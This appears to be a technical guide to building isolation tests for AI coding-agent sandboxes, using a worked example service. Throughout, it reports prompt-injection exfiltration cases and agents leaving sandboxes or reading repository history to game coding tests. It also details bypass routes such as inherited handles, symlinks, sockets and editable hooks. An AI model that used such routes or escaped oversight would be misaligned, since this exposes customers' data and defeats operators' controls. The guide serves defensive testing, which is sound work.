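# Isolation tests for AI agent processes: databases, trusted mirrors, other workspaces and adapter credentials

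## What an agent process can reach, and why it must be treated as untrusted

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions it proposes, such as editing a file or running a shell command. Agents are commonly used for programming. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes agents that review a bug report, write and test a fix, push the patch and ask a person to review it. The machine that runs an agent's commands often also holds other people's data. A sandbox, which is an execution environment with restricted rights, should keep the commands away from that data, and an isolation test checks whether it does. The tester runs a program, called a stand-in process, in the same place and with the same rights as the agent's commands, and has it try to read forbidden resources. Each attempt to read one forbidden resource by one path is called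 a probe.

A service that runs many agent tasks at once has to protect its own database, its trusted copies of code and packages, each task's files, and the credentials it uses to log in to outside systems.

### Model, harness, tools and adapters

A language model only produces text. That text can name a tool and its arguments, but application code has to interpret and perform the call, as AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation* explains. The harness is the trusted program in charge of this. It starts the agent process, passes it tasks and collects its results. In OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents*, the harness also calls the model, handles approvals and keeps the record of the run. The agent process, which includes all its child processes, runs the commands in the model's output. It works in a workspace, the files and execution environment for one task. An adapter is a trusted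 component that connects the agent to an outside service, such as a code host or model provider, and holds the credential for that service.

Designers disagree about where the harness should sit. OpenAI's guide recommends keeping it outside the sandbox, together with billing and audit logs, and treats a harness inside the sandbox as a convenience for prototypes. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* adds that this separation helps keep credentials away from where model-written code runs. Anthropic documents the opposite layout, in which its coding agent Claude Code runs wholly inside the boundary. Both layouts have drawbacks. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the desktop agent Claude Cowork first ran entirely inside a virtual machine, so no outside process had the authority to grant an exception. But any startup failure made the whole product unusable,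 so Anthropic moved the agent's control loop outside. When testing either layout, anything that shares a compartment with the agent process counts as readable, including the harness's own keys, and anything outside that answers requests counts as a possible route.

All of these designs deliberately let the agent run code, because a programming agent has to execute its code to see whether it works. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which the company's AI Red Team wrote in January 2026, refers to this as arbitrary code execution "by design". The service therefore grants with every task the capability that an attacker is usually trying to gain.

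A filter on commands makes a poor boundary because the harness can inspect a command before it starts but cannot see what the resulting subprocess does. A harmless-looking command to run the tests will run whatever the tests contain, and installing a package can execute scripts that came with it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, reports that a system called ShellSieve had a language model propose ways around 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, then tried the proposals in a sandbox. Between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent of the lists proved fragile, depending on the class of bypass. NVIDIA recommends enforcing limits in the operating system, where they cover every process in the sandbox however it started. In separate guidance, it advises treating all model-generated code as untrusted output. "Untrusted"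 here describes the designer's assumption about a program, not a judgment of whoever wrote it.

### Three causes of a forbidden read

The best-known cause is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that the agent handles, such as a bug report or a README file. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains that the model does not distinguish instructions from data, and calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a trusted program that a caller tricks into using its own rights on the caller's behalf. The Record quotes the NCSC's view that prompt injection will remain a "residual risk" that no product can fully remove.

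Training reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in one injection benchmark succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt, and around 5 to 6 per cent after 100 adaptive attempts. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher e-mailed an Anthropic employee and persuaded them to paste in a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not detect the attack, because the instruction came from the user.

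An agent can overstep its task by mistake, without any attacker involved. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* gives the example of an agent that is supposed to set up a GitHub login and opens a file of stored passwords "to save you a step". Rashidi cites a measurement in which agents took benign but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1 per cent under realistic prompting. That figure is a maximum and covers every kind of out-of-scope action, so it is weak evidence of how often agents read forbidden files, but it suggests that mistakes are routine.

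Some agents also pursue a task past its limits. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the persistence of models trained for long tasks gives them more opportunities for unwanted actions, and that OpenAI paused internal access to one such model after failures its evaluations had missed. According to IT Brief New Zealand, earlier systems tended to stop at a sandbox limit, while this one kept looking for ways around it. Anthropic has seen Claude models search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test and leave a sandbox to finish a task.

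One test serves for all three causes because an operating system allows or refuses access to a file according to the process's identity, its permissions and the handles it already holds, whatever the reason for the attempt. Anthropic makes the same point about credentials, arguing that if they never enter the sandbox, nobody can extract them from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model that tries something creative. *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, from the security vendor CrowdStrike, likewise applies a single threat model to all of these causes and to defects in the harness. A tester can therefore use a stand-in process that attempts the read, without writing a working injection or waiting for a mistake.

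A mistaken agent will probably try the obvious path once, but a determined one may try everything it can find, so the probes have to be as thorough as the determined one. *OS isolation*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, gives the same advice about grading students' programs, where most submissions are merely buggy but the grader should design for the hostile one. Good behaviour also doesn't prove that the boundary works, because an agent that never touched the database in a month of use may have had no reason to.

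### The example service

A small invented coding-agent service illustrates the four resources. It runs on one host, with 20 workspaces active at a time for different customers. A Postgres database holds accounts, task descriptions and transcripts. A repository mirror keeps copies of the customers' code with its full history, and a package mirror keeps the software dependencies. An adapter connects the service to a code host and holds a token that can fetch code and push changes. For each task, the harness creates a workspace, copies in one repository and starts an agent process.

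Reading the database would expose the widest range of data. One query could reveal every customer's data, including that of people whose tasks finished months ago, along with any secrets a developer stored in a table for convenience.

The trusted mirrors are harder to handle because the agent process needs part of what they hold. The repository mirror contains the private code of all customers, and its history keeps passwords that somebody committed by accident and later deleted. It may also contain a finished version of the fix the agent is working on. If the agent could read it, the agent's result would be worthless as evidence of its ability. Most of the package mirror is public software, which is harmless to read. The harm would come from reading customers' private packages, or the mirror's own configuration if it includes a login.

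An agent process in one workspace could try to read the 19 others. If it succeeded, one customer's unfinished code would be exposed to another customer's task. Workspaces also tend to contain live secrets, and NVIDIA mentions API tokens in local settings files as a typical example.

Anyone who obtains the adapter's token can use it from any machine, even after the task ends, until it expires or someone revokes it. Because the token can push changes, a thief could alter a customer's code without accessing the host again.

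### Reach, and Lampson's confinement problem

File permissions alone do not settle whether the agent process can get at any of this. The quantity to test is its reach: everything it can access directly, together with everything that a trusted program within its range will do on request. For an agent process p, which can send requests to trusted programs t₁, t₂ and so on,

R(p) = D(p) ∪ A(t₁, p) ∪ A(t₂, p) ∪ …

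Here D(p) is what p can access with its own rights, and A(t, p) is what the program t will fetch or do at p's request, including whatever t obtains from other programs.

An agent process can reach more than its own permissions suggest, both directly and through requests to other programs. AI Engineer explains that a new Linux process normally inherits its parent's open file handles and can inherit its environment variables, and that the handles stay open even when a different program takes over the process. An agent process could therefore hold an open Postgres connection that it has no permission to open itself. A mirror's web server may serve any repository to any caller on the host. The Docker daemon, which runs in the background and manages containers, will attach the host's entire file system to a new container on request.

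An agent's reach also includes any outside services it is approved to use. Claude Cowork's network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's own interface, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the workspace could get Claude to upload the user's other files through that interface to an attacker's account. The filter checked where each request was going but not whose account it was for. Anthropic now regards each entry on a list of allowed destinations as a "capability grant", because it opens every function available at that address. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* reports similar results with GitHub and the package manager npm.

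In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs a borrowed program on private data and wants to be sure that it passes nothing back to its owner. Lampson noted that the program could remember data from one call to the next, write it to a file, send a message, or encode it in the bill. It could also lock and unlock a shared file in a pattern, or vary the load on the machine so that another program could read the signal. He sorted these leaks into storage, legitimate channels and covert channels, which are not intended to carry information at all. In the example service, files left over from an earlier task are storage, the text of a commit is a legitimate channel, and the speed of the shared host is a covert channel.

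Lampson's first remedy was total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program. He thought this impractical, and it plainly is for an agent that must fetch packages and push code. His second rule was transitivity, which requires that any untrusted program called by a confined program also be confined. An unconfined program must therefore guard against leaks itself to be trusted, and these programs supply the A terms in the formula.

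Lampson thought people already knew well enough how to keep a program away from data that nobody gave it. Agent services still fail to do this. In the February exercise at Anthropic, the credentials file was readable. Lampson also doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. That doubt applies fully to isolation tests, because probes can only cover paths that a person thought of or a program generated.

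### Four strengths of a limit

Limits on an agent process's access differ in what it takes to bypass them. The table shows four kinds of limit for the example service's database. The scores come from *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open framework for comparing sandboxes that rates the strength of each layer of defence from 0 (nothing) to 4.

| Limit | Applied to the database | Score | What gets past it |
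|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | The prompt forbids database queries | 1 | The model itself, and any script, since scripts never see the prompt |
| Setting the process can ignore | An environment variable directs traffic to a filtering proxy | 1 | Any program that opens its own connection |
| Rule enforced from outside | The host blocks connections to Postgres | 2 or 3 | A fault in the rule or in whatever enforces it |
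| Absence of the resource | The sandbox has no network device and no database files | 4 | A trusted program that passes requests on |

*Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a longer text of the framework, defines the levels. Level 1, "cooperative", covers both advisory restrictions and settings that a process can skip. These deserve separate rows because a setting steers well-behaved programs, while an instruction has no effect on any program the model starts. At level 2, a separate program enforces the rule, but the operator can still change it from outside. Level 3 covers kernel mechanisms that even the operator cannot weaken during the session. Level 4 is structural, so the thing to protect does not exist inside the sandbox. Any escape hatch caps the score at 1, which is severe but reasonable. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides for each command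 whether to enforce the sandbox, so a persuasive injection or a tired user clicking "approve" can get a command run without it.

The scale gives its top score to an external credential proxy (a credential broker), which adds the secret to permitted requests so that the agent process never holds it. The score measures whether the process holds the secret, but not what the process can reach by getting the proxy to use it.

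The taxonomy's scores for particular products call for more caution than its scale. The framework is at version 1.0, pending community review. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, dates it to March 2026 and notes that nearly all its product entries are based on documentation. The taxonomy's longer text describes scores based on documentation as preliminary and calls for hands-on checks of any claim at level 3 or above. The scores still illustrate how unevenly one product can protect different things. E2B, a hosted sandbox, gets 4 for separating the agent from the host but 1 for credentials, because it passes secrets in environment variables that the agent can read freely.

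### Containers, user-space kernels and microVMs

A container is a group of ordinary processes that get a restricted view of files, processes and network from the kernel, the core of the operating system. All containers on a host share that kernel, so a flaw in it can expose everything. The code that starts containers can also have flaws. AI Engineer describes a 2024 advisory about one such program, runc, in which leaked file handles could give a container process access to the host's files. Configuration matters just as much. The UT Austin slides compare two Docker commands that both create a container. One grants access to the host's whole file system and the daemon's control socket, while the other grants only a read-only directory, some scratch space and no network. According to the slides, security depends on what the operator delegates, not on whether the result is called a container.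 The taxonomy rates plain containers 2, or 3 with additional kernel-enforced filters.

A user-space kernel is a program that sits between the workload and the host's kernel. In gVisor, the best-known example, a component called the Sentry handles the workload's system calls and makes only a narrow set of calls to the host, while another, the Gofer, manages file access. The host kernel still has to be sound, and some Linux programs will not run because gVisor implements only part of the Linux system call interface. Anthropic uses gVisor for code that Claude runs on claude.ai, with a file system that lasts for one session. NVIDIA prefers user-space kernels to a fully shared kernel but considers their guarantees potentially weaker than those of full virtualization. User-space kernels score 3.

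A microVM is a virtual machine cut down to a small monitor program and a few virtual devices. The workload gets its own kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel must still get past the monitor and the host. Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services announced in 2018, is the usual example, and the taxonomy scores microVMs at 4. That score rates the isolation boundary itself, but operators routinely add ways through it, such as shared disks and management channels. Firecracker's guidance also leaves network filtering to the host. If the host leaves a route to Postgres open and the workspace contains a password, an agent process in a microVM can query the database as easily as one in a container.

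Anthropic's experience suggests testing custom-built components first. The hypervisor, gVisor and the kernel's system-call filter have been dependable across its products, and the part that failed in the upload incident was the network proxy the company had written itself. One company's record is limited evidence, but the reasoning is sound because many well-resourced attackers have already spent years attacking the widely used components, while nobody has yet attacked the mounts, proxies and adapters that a new service puts around them.

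### Whether blocking reads is optional

The ranking of controls in NVIDIA's January 2026 list seems to weaken the case for all this effort. Three are mandatory: restricting outbound network traffic, blocking writes outside the workspace, and blocking writes to configuration files anywhere. Preventing reads outside the workspace is only recommended, along with virtualization, secret injection, fresh approval for every exception, regular renewal of the sandbox, and sandboxing the whole development tool and everything it starts.

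The order makes sense for a developer's own computer, which is the main subject of NVIDIA's guidance. The agent often needs to read personal settings files to reproduce the developer's environment. Writing to a startup file can give an attacker lasting control. Reading does less damage as long as the network controls hold, because the data can't be sent out.

That last assumption does not hold for the example service, because its agent process is allowed to send its work back to a customer and on to the code host. If one customer's task reads another customer's files, the results can disclose them through a route the network filter permits. With 20 workspaces on one host, the owner of the data and the person instructing the agent are usually different people. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends separate environments for users or workloads that must not share data, and keeping third-party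 credentials outside the environment, which is appropriate for this setting. NVIDIA's emphasis may be moving the same way. Its July 2026 guidance includes secret management among its four headline measures, though that document is about company-wide deployments and does not withdraw the earlier ranking.

For a shared service, the mandatory controls should therefore include blocking reads of the four resources. The write controls must also remain mandatory, partly because a process can use write access to gain read access. NVIDIA notes that hooks, commands that run automatically on certain events, often execute outside the sandbox. An agent process that can edit a hook can make it read the database with the harness's rights.

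## How to build a test that can fail

An isolation test is only useful if a broken boundary would make it fail. This is hard to arrange because the usual signs of working isolation (an error, a timeout, an empty listing) also appear when the probe itself is broken. A working probe can also miss the path an agent could use to escape. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a program that runs each coding-agent job in a container, along with a growing set of scripted escape attempts. All seven versions of the program withstood every attempt in their own set, from 52 out of 52 for the first to 200 out of 200 for the last. Yet the AI agents that built and attacked the program demonstrated nine serious ways through the first three versions. None of the nine broke the container itself; they went through things the host shared with it, such as a step in which the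 host installed a package that the agent had edited. Some of the scripts were also faulty, and the second version's score rose from 57 to 60 out of 60 once the builders repaired them.

Working in a fixed order avoids most of these errors. The tester lists the forbidden resources and the paths to each, plants canaries, starts the stand-in process through the production launcher, runs the probes, runs the controls, and judges each result.

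### Resources, paths and moments

The list of resources should give actual locations. In the example service, "the database" includes the Postgres data files, the nightly backup and any export that a developer left in a shared folder. The adapter's token may be in a configuration file, the adapter's memory and the environment of the script that starts it. A design document will list only the intended copies, so the tester needs the people who run the service to help find the others.

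An agent process has six kinds of path to these places:

- It can open a file.
- It can connect to a local socket, an endpoint through which programs on one machine exchange data.
- It can use the network, including addresses on the host itself.
- It can read the environment, meaning its own variables or those of another process that it can inspect.
- It may hold an inherited handle, such as an open file or connection.
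- It can make a tool call, asking the harness or another trusted program to fetch something.

Each path needs its own probe because different paths often have different rules. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* documents separate settings in the coding agent Codex for outside domains, for local and private addresses, and for local sockets. A probe that fails to reach a public website therefore doesn't show whether the agent can reach the database's socket. Permitted services need probes too. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) reports that the models that escaped an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 had no direct internet access and got out through a package cache. Nguyen reports a similar fault, one of nine, in which the model server that the agent had to use would fetch web addresses named in a request.

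For the example service, the resources and paths give 24 combinations. The table shows a typical target for each.

| Resource | File | Local socket | Network | Environment | Inherited handle | Tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Data files, backups | Postgres socket | Postgres port | Connection string with password | Harness's open connection | Query or search tool |
| Trusted mirrors | Repository and package folders | Mirror's control socket | Request for another customer's repository | Mirror login | Open repository folder | Fetch or install tool |
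| Other workspaces | Neighbouring folders, shared scratch space | Container daemon's socket | Another task's test server | Variables of another task's processes | Open folder from an earlier task | File tool with an outside path |
| Adapter token | Configuration file | Adapter's control socket | Adapter's diagnostic page | Token in a start-up variable | Open configuration file | Push tool's error message |

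The tester runs each combination at four moments, which makes 4 × 6 × 4 = 96 cells. If every cell has its own control run, the total is up to 192 runs.

The first time to run the test is at the start of a task, before any other command. A mid-task run can find things that did not exist at the start, such as a connection that the harness opened to save a transcript. The second is after the host restarts, when services may start in a different order and an agent process might start before the firewall has loaded its rules. The third is when a new task reuses a sandbox, which may contain leftovers from an earlier task.

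The expected result of a test can depend on when it runs. According to OpenAI, the cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while a setup phase installs dependencies, then removes them before the agent starts. A probe during setup would find the secrets by design, so the test should run after they are removed. It should also look for copies that a setup script wrote to disk.

Some cells will not apply. If the mirrors have no control socket, the tester can omit four cells. If the service destroys every sandbox after one task, the tester can omit all 24 reuse cells, provided somebody has confirmed the destruction. The tester should record the reason for each omission, because a change to the service can make that reason false. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) is suitably explicit about such a limit. Its containers exclude the benchmark's hidden answers from their file systems, but the paper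 does not claim that they isolate the network.

### Planting canaries

With a canary in the database, a test can check whether output came from there by searching for an exact string. The canary has to be long and random so that nobody can produce it by accident. A string of 64 random hexadecimal characters has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so the chance of hitting it in n different guesses is n/2²⁵⁶, which is negligible for any number of guesses a computer could make.

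The stand-in process must not know the canary value. If the tester gives it the canary to look for, a program that merely prints its own arguments will seem to have leaked it. The list of values should therefore stay with a separate checker outside the sandbox, and the stand-in should return whatever it can read. Singh uses the same logic to test whether coding agents remember earlier sessions. The benchmark generates random markers and keeps them out of both the later prompt and the container's files, so an agent that reproduces one exactly must have remembered it.

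Every hiding place should get a different canary value so that a hit identifies the source. In the example service, each of the 20 workspaces has its own canary, and the database has separate ones in the accounts table, the transcripts and the backup. Using new values for each run prevents an old canary in a log file from being mistaken for a new leak. Canaries are also useful in folder and file names, because a process that can't open a customer's folder may still be able to list it, and a project's name can be confidential.

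The best canary for the adapter is a working credential for an empty test account. A made-up string would show whether the agent process can read the credential, but not whether it can use it. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* recommends dedicated test credentials and a new set after each assessment, because the old ones can end up in logs, test files and reports.

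### Starting the stand-in process in the right place

The stand-in process has to match the agent process in its image (the packaged file system it starts from), user account, mounts (the folders attached from outside), network, environment and inherited handles. The simplest way to ensure this is to have the production launcher start the stand-in instead of the agent's command.

Suppose a tester runs the checks from an administrator's shell on the host instead of from the agent process. The shell runs under a different account, so it may be able to read Postgres files that the agent process can't. It also uses the host's network, so the sandbox's firewall rules don't apply to it. These differences produce false alarms, which somebody will probably investigate. False passes are more dangerous because they go unnoticed. A fresh shell has none of the harness's variables or open connections,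 so the tester looks for the adapter's token in the environment, finds nothing and records a pass, even though the real agent process inherits the token every time it starts. Opening a shell inside the running container corrects the image and the mounts, but the shell's open handles still come from the command that opened it.

In *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran research agents' shell commands in a sandbox with a cleared environment and no network. A check before the main experiment found that the sandbox's first process had still inherited the controlling program's environment, including a provider credential. Its command line also contained host paths and a label that revealed the experimental condition. They fixed the fault and report that no shell command had read the exposed data during development. Environment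 probes have to cover every process visible from inside the sandbox, because printing only the shell's own variables would have missed this leak.

The user account that a probe runs under matters just as much. *RecreationWorld* (2026), a set of test environments for agents that operate computers, runs the agent under a dedicated account and keeps the reference software and hidden tests in folders that only the controlling account can open. A probe run under the controlling account could read everything, so it would not show whether the agent can open those folders.

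Some products include a launcher for such tests. OpenAI says that the programs Codex starts, such as package managers and test runners, inherit its sandbox's limits, and Codex has a command that runs any program under the same sandbox. Running a test with this command is a good way to check file and network rules. It gives weaker evidence about environment variables and inherited handles, because these depend on the parent process, which here is a person's terminal rather than Codex.

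A test can use the production launcher without attacking production data. AWS advises building a test environment similar enough to production for the findings to be valid, but separate enough that no attempt can reach real resources. For the example service, that means a second copy with the same launcher, images and firewall rules, but with invented customers. The two copies can drift apart, and then a pass in one no longer applies to the other. Nguyen guards against this by starting agent runs only if eight recorded hashes (short fingerprints of the image, code, settings and model files) still match.

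### Control runs and the four outcomes

Suppose the stand-in process tries to connect to Postgres and gives up after five seconds. The firewall may have dropped the connection, as the tester hopes. But Postgres could instead have been down, its address could have changed, or the host could have been too busy to answer. These causes all look the same from inside the sandbox.

A control run shows whether the firewall rule blocked the probe or the probe was broken. In the test copy, the tester removes the firewall rule, gives the stand-in a valid password and repeats the probe with everything else unchanged. If the stand-in now returns the database's canary, the probe works and the rule stopped it the first time. If the control also times out, the first timeout is not evidence that the rule works.

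The best control keeps the sandbox in place and opens only the boundary that the probe is testing. Running the control on the host shows that Postgres is up and that the probe's code is correct, but the probe could still fail inside the sandbox because the image lacks a library it needs, even if the firewall blocks nothing.

Probes should also depend on as few other things as possible. *RecreationWorld* has probes contact numeric public addresses to confirm that its sandbox has no route to the internet. A probe that used a website's name could fail because the name lookup failed, even if the sandbox could reach the internet.

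A "not found" result needs even more care than a timeout. If the stand-in looks for a neighbouring workspace at the path where the host keeps it and finds nothing, the launcher may still have attached the parent folder under a different name, leaving the neighbour's files readable a few directories away. No control run at the original path would reveal this. To establish that something is absent, the test must have the stand-in return everything it can read in the visible file system, so that the checker can search it for the canary.

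With these precautions, every cell ends in one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Result of the probe | Result of the control run |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked | The canary appears in the probe's output or anywhere else it should not be | Makes no difference |
| Denied | The target exists, but the attempt ends in a refusal or timeout | The canary appears |
| Absent | A full search finds no such file, address, variable or handle | The canary appears |
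| Inconclusive | No canary | No canary, or no control run |

For a denied cell, the tester should note which component refused the request. If Postgres rejects the password, the database is still safe, but the stand-in has reached a server that the firewall was supposed to block, so one leaked password would be enough to give access to the database.

An inconclusive cell has to hold up a release, just as a leak does. *Parallax* (2026) describes a design that keeps an agent apart from the trusted engine that supervises it. At start-up, before any call to a language model, the agent process tries to write a file on the host, read a known host file, connect to an unauthorised address and access the engine's process. If any attempt succeeds, the system refuses to start. This check fails closed when it finds a leak, and it puts the probes in the right place. Taken literally, though, the rule misses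 broken probes, because an attempt that crashes has not succeeded and the system would start. The check also covers only one of the four moments.

The checker needs its own controls. Nguyen tested the program that grades agents' bug fixes by checking that it accepted a known correct fix for each task and rejected an empty one. It accepted all 580 correct fixes but also one empty fix, so that task had to be removed. The equivalent for an isolation test is to place a canary where the checker should find it, then run a harmless task in which the checker should find none.

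A broader version of this idea is to break the protection on purpose and check whether the test suite detects it. Liu and colleagues had AI agents write 219 tests for a fixed list of 64 requirements, covering isolation and other properties of their system. They then deliberately introduced 52 faults, and the tests detected all of them. This result covers only faults that somebody thought to introduce, but it is much better evidence than passing tests alone. In the example service, a tester could loosen a folder's permissions, pass the token in a variable or leave a connection open, and confirm each time that the matching cell changes to "leaked".

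### Searching beyond the probe's output

A probe can fail while the data escapes by another route. Suppose the stand-in process leaves a link in its workspace that points to a file outside it. The stand-in can't open the file, so its output contains only an error. When the task ends, the harness collects the results using its own permissions, follows the link and copies the file into the customer's archive. The archive now contains the canary, but a tester who checked only the probe's output would have recorded "denied". Links caused three of the nine serious faults that Nguyen lists. One leaked a host file, one led the host to overwrite a file, and one misdirected the host's cleanup.

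The checker should search everything the task can influence: the finished result, commit messages, the harness's logs, error messages, stored transcripts and the other workspaces. Harnesses often feed error messages back to the model, so if a database call fails and its error message includes the password, the agent process can receive the password without any successful read.

Outgoing traffic is harder to search because most of it is encrypted. The tester can search it at a proxy that handles the unencrypted request, or replace the outside destination with a test server that records what arrives. The search should include common encodings of the canary, since software along the way may encode it even when nobody is trying to hide it.

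*AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agent security, takes a similar approach. Its sandbox can record the processes that each tool call starts, the files it opens or changes and the connections it makes, so the evaluation does not have to rely on the agent's account. In an isolation test, these records can also confirm that the probe made its attempt. However, searching for a string will not detect Lampson's covert channels, in which the value may never appear in one piece.

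### SandboxEval and what followed

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) is an early set of tests along these lines. It contains 51 handwritten Python programs, each imitating something that hostile model-generated code might do. Nineteen look for information about the system, its folders and its files. Seventeen concern changes to files and permissions, eight try to communicate with the outside, and seven cover dangerous operations such as filling the disk or shutting down the machine.

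Rabin and colleagues ran the programs on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems, which runs untrusted code in containers under gVisor, without administrator rights and with nearly all network traffic blocked. They ran the tests that only read information as written. For changes to files, they checked the access rights without making the change. For many of the riskier actions, they ran a harmless operation instead to indicate whether the real one was possible. They acknowledge that the real action could still turn out differently.

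In tests of Dyff, all eight attempts at outside communication failed, and the code could not open the administrator's home folder or see other users' processes. The notable finding was a configuration issue that exposed keys, network addresses and hashes in environment variables. Any program could read them without an exploit, despite the platform's several layers of protection. This led to a review of whether the container needed those variables.

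All of the communication tests succeeded when Rabin and colleagues ran them on a research laptop. This serves as a control, showing that the programs worked and the outside services were available, but it can't rule out that the tests failed in Dyff's container because something was missing from it.

SandboxEval's outcome classes are a larger weakness. There are three: accessed, denied and unknown. "Denied" includes any case in which the code did not return the expected result, so it combines refusals, absent resources and some broken tests. The suite also covers only part of the matrix. It tests files, the network and the environment, but not local sockets, inherited handles or requests to a trusted program on the host. Because it is a general suite, it has no probes for a particular service's database or neighbouring workspaces. Running it would be a sensible use of the first hour of testing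 the example service, but the tester would still have to write most of the probes.

SandboxEval dates from April 2025, and the field has since moved towards live attackers. Rashidi describes SandboxEscapeBench, in which capable models found and exploited known kinds of weakness planted in containers. Rabin and colleagues also tried having models write their tests. The small Code Llama models they used produced mostly unusable programs, but that result doesn't show what current models can do. Rashidi also notes that researchers almost never compare isolation designs and access-control designs on a shared benchmark, so someone choosing between layers of protection has little published evidence to use.

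### Finding out which layer stopped a probe

The vendor Red Hat ran a small comparison of this kind in *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (July 2026). It set up three pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs containers. They had the same image, coding agent and model, and differed only in their protection. One ran inside a microVM. Another used OpenShell, an NVIDIA sandbox that restricts files, system calls and network destinations but shares the host's kernel. The third had both.

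Red Hat tried two attacks on each pod. In the first, a command read the process's environment variables and sent them to a listener elsewhere in the cluster. Red Hat ran this command directly, without a model, assuming that a prompt injection would sometimes succeed. The second attack used a known Linux kernel flaw to alter the cached copy of a read-only file. To see whether the change spread, Red Hat started a fresh pod from the same image on the same machine and read the file there. It cleared the cache between tests so that one test could not affect the next.

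| Attack | MicroVM only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send environment variables to a listener | Leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Alter a file through the kernel flaw | Contained | Spread to the fresh pod | Contained |

Each attack succeeded in at least one pod, so the "blocked" and "contained" results can't be due to a broken attack. The two single-layer pods show that OpenShell's network filter stopped the first attack and the microVM stopped the second. The pod with both layers could not have shown this on its own. Red Hat did not include a pod with neither layer, which would have completed the design but probably added little, since each attack had already succeeded against one layer.

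"Blocked" here means only that OpenShell's filter refused the outgoing request, which is narrower than its meaning in an isolation test. The filter did not stop the command from reading the variables. In the example service, the same cell would count as leaked because the process could still return the secret in its results.

Red Hat sells the microVM layer as part of OpenShift, and the article recommends using both layers there. The choice of test attacks also made that recommendation almost inevitable, because only the filter could stop one and only the microVM could stop the other. The results are still believable, because the mechanisms are well understood and Red Hat published the configuration and scripts so that others can repeat the tests. They show that the two layers stop different attacks, but not how often a real service would need each layer.

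The method is easy to apply to the matrix. In the test copy of the example service, the tester can switch off one layer at a time and repeat the probes for the cells marked "denied". If a probe reaches the database with the firewall rule off, the database depends on that rule alone. If the probe still fails, either another layer is also protecting the database or the probe is broken. The only way to find out which is to repeat the probe with every layer on that path switched off.

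## Databases: closing the direct route and the route through a query tool

A firewall rule in front of Postgres blocks only one route to the example service's data. The same rows are also stored in files, backups and logs, and a trusted program with a database login may return them on request. A defence that blocks one route often has no effect on another.

### Where an agent process could find the data

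Postgres can accept connections through a network port and through a local socket, which appears as a file on the host. Blocking the port does not block the socket. If the launcher mounts the socket's folder in the sandbox, the agent process can try to connect through the socket, and some installations accept local connections without a password.

The same login can also see different data depending on how it connects. In an example from the *Row Security Policies* chapter of the official PostgreSQL documentation, an administrator connecting over the network sees an empty table because a rule reserves its rows for administrators on the local socket. A tester who tried only the network port would wrongly conclude that the administrator's login can't read the table.

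Anyone who can read the server's data files can read the rows without logging in, so the database's permissions don't apply. The recovery log, where Postgres records changes so it can repair itself after a crash, also contains row data.

Backups are an even more convenient target because a good backup holds every customer's rows, protected only by file permissions or encryption. The PostgreSQL documentation warns that silently leaving rows out of a backup could be "disastrous" and describes a setting that makes the query fail instead. Server logs hold less, but they can include the text of queries and the values in them.

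The remaining route is a query tool, a trusted program that logs in to the database and answers the agent's requests. Suppose the example service has one that lets an agent search earlier tasks for the same customer. The agent needs some of these requests to succeed, so the test has to check what the answers contain.

### What each defence stops

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
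| No network route | Connections from the sandbox to the Postgres port | The local socket, files, backups, logs and query tools |
| No credential | Logins that require a password | Sockets that need no password, connections already open, files and query tools |
| Limited grants | Reads of tables and columns that the role may not use | Every row of the tables that it may use |
| Row-level security | Reads of rows that the rules filter out | Exempt roles, some views and functions, and copies outside the database |

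The agent process in the example service doesn't need its own database connection. The port should be blocked, the socket should be absent, and the process should not be able to read the password, since a stolen connection string is as dangerous as any other stolen credential. Grants and row-level security matter mainly for the query tool, which does need a connection.

A role in Postgres is a database account or a group of accounts, and a grant gives it permission to use a table or some of its columns. *Postgres Roles*, from the Postgres hosting company Supabase, recommends a separate account for every outside service, which also lets the operator see which service ran which query. The search tool's role needs to read the tasks table but not the accounts table. A tester should also check which other roles it belongs to. Members of the built-in role pg_read_all_data can read every table as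 if they had a grant for each one. This access would not appear in a list of the individual grants.

An isolation test can wrongly pass when database access is granted by column. In an example from PostgreSQL's documentation, a user called Alice queries a whole table of user accounts and gets "permission denied" because she can't read the column of password hashes. When she names the other columns in her query, she gets them for every user. A test that only tried to read the whole table at once would pass, even though Alice could read nearly all of it.

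A grant can't separate two customers whose tasks share a table. Row-level security does this with policies, which are conditions that Postgres checks for each row before returning it. There are several ways to get the setup wrong:

- If nobody has switched row-level security on for a table, any role with a grant can read all its rows.
- If somebody switches it on without writing a policy, ordinary roles see no rows at all.
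- If somebody switches it off later, the policies stay in the database, but Postgres ignores them.

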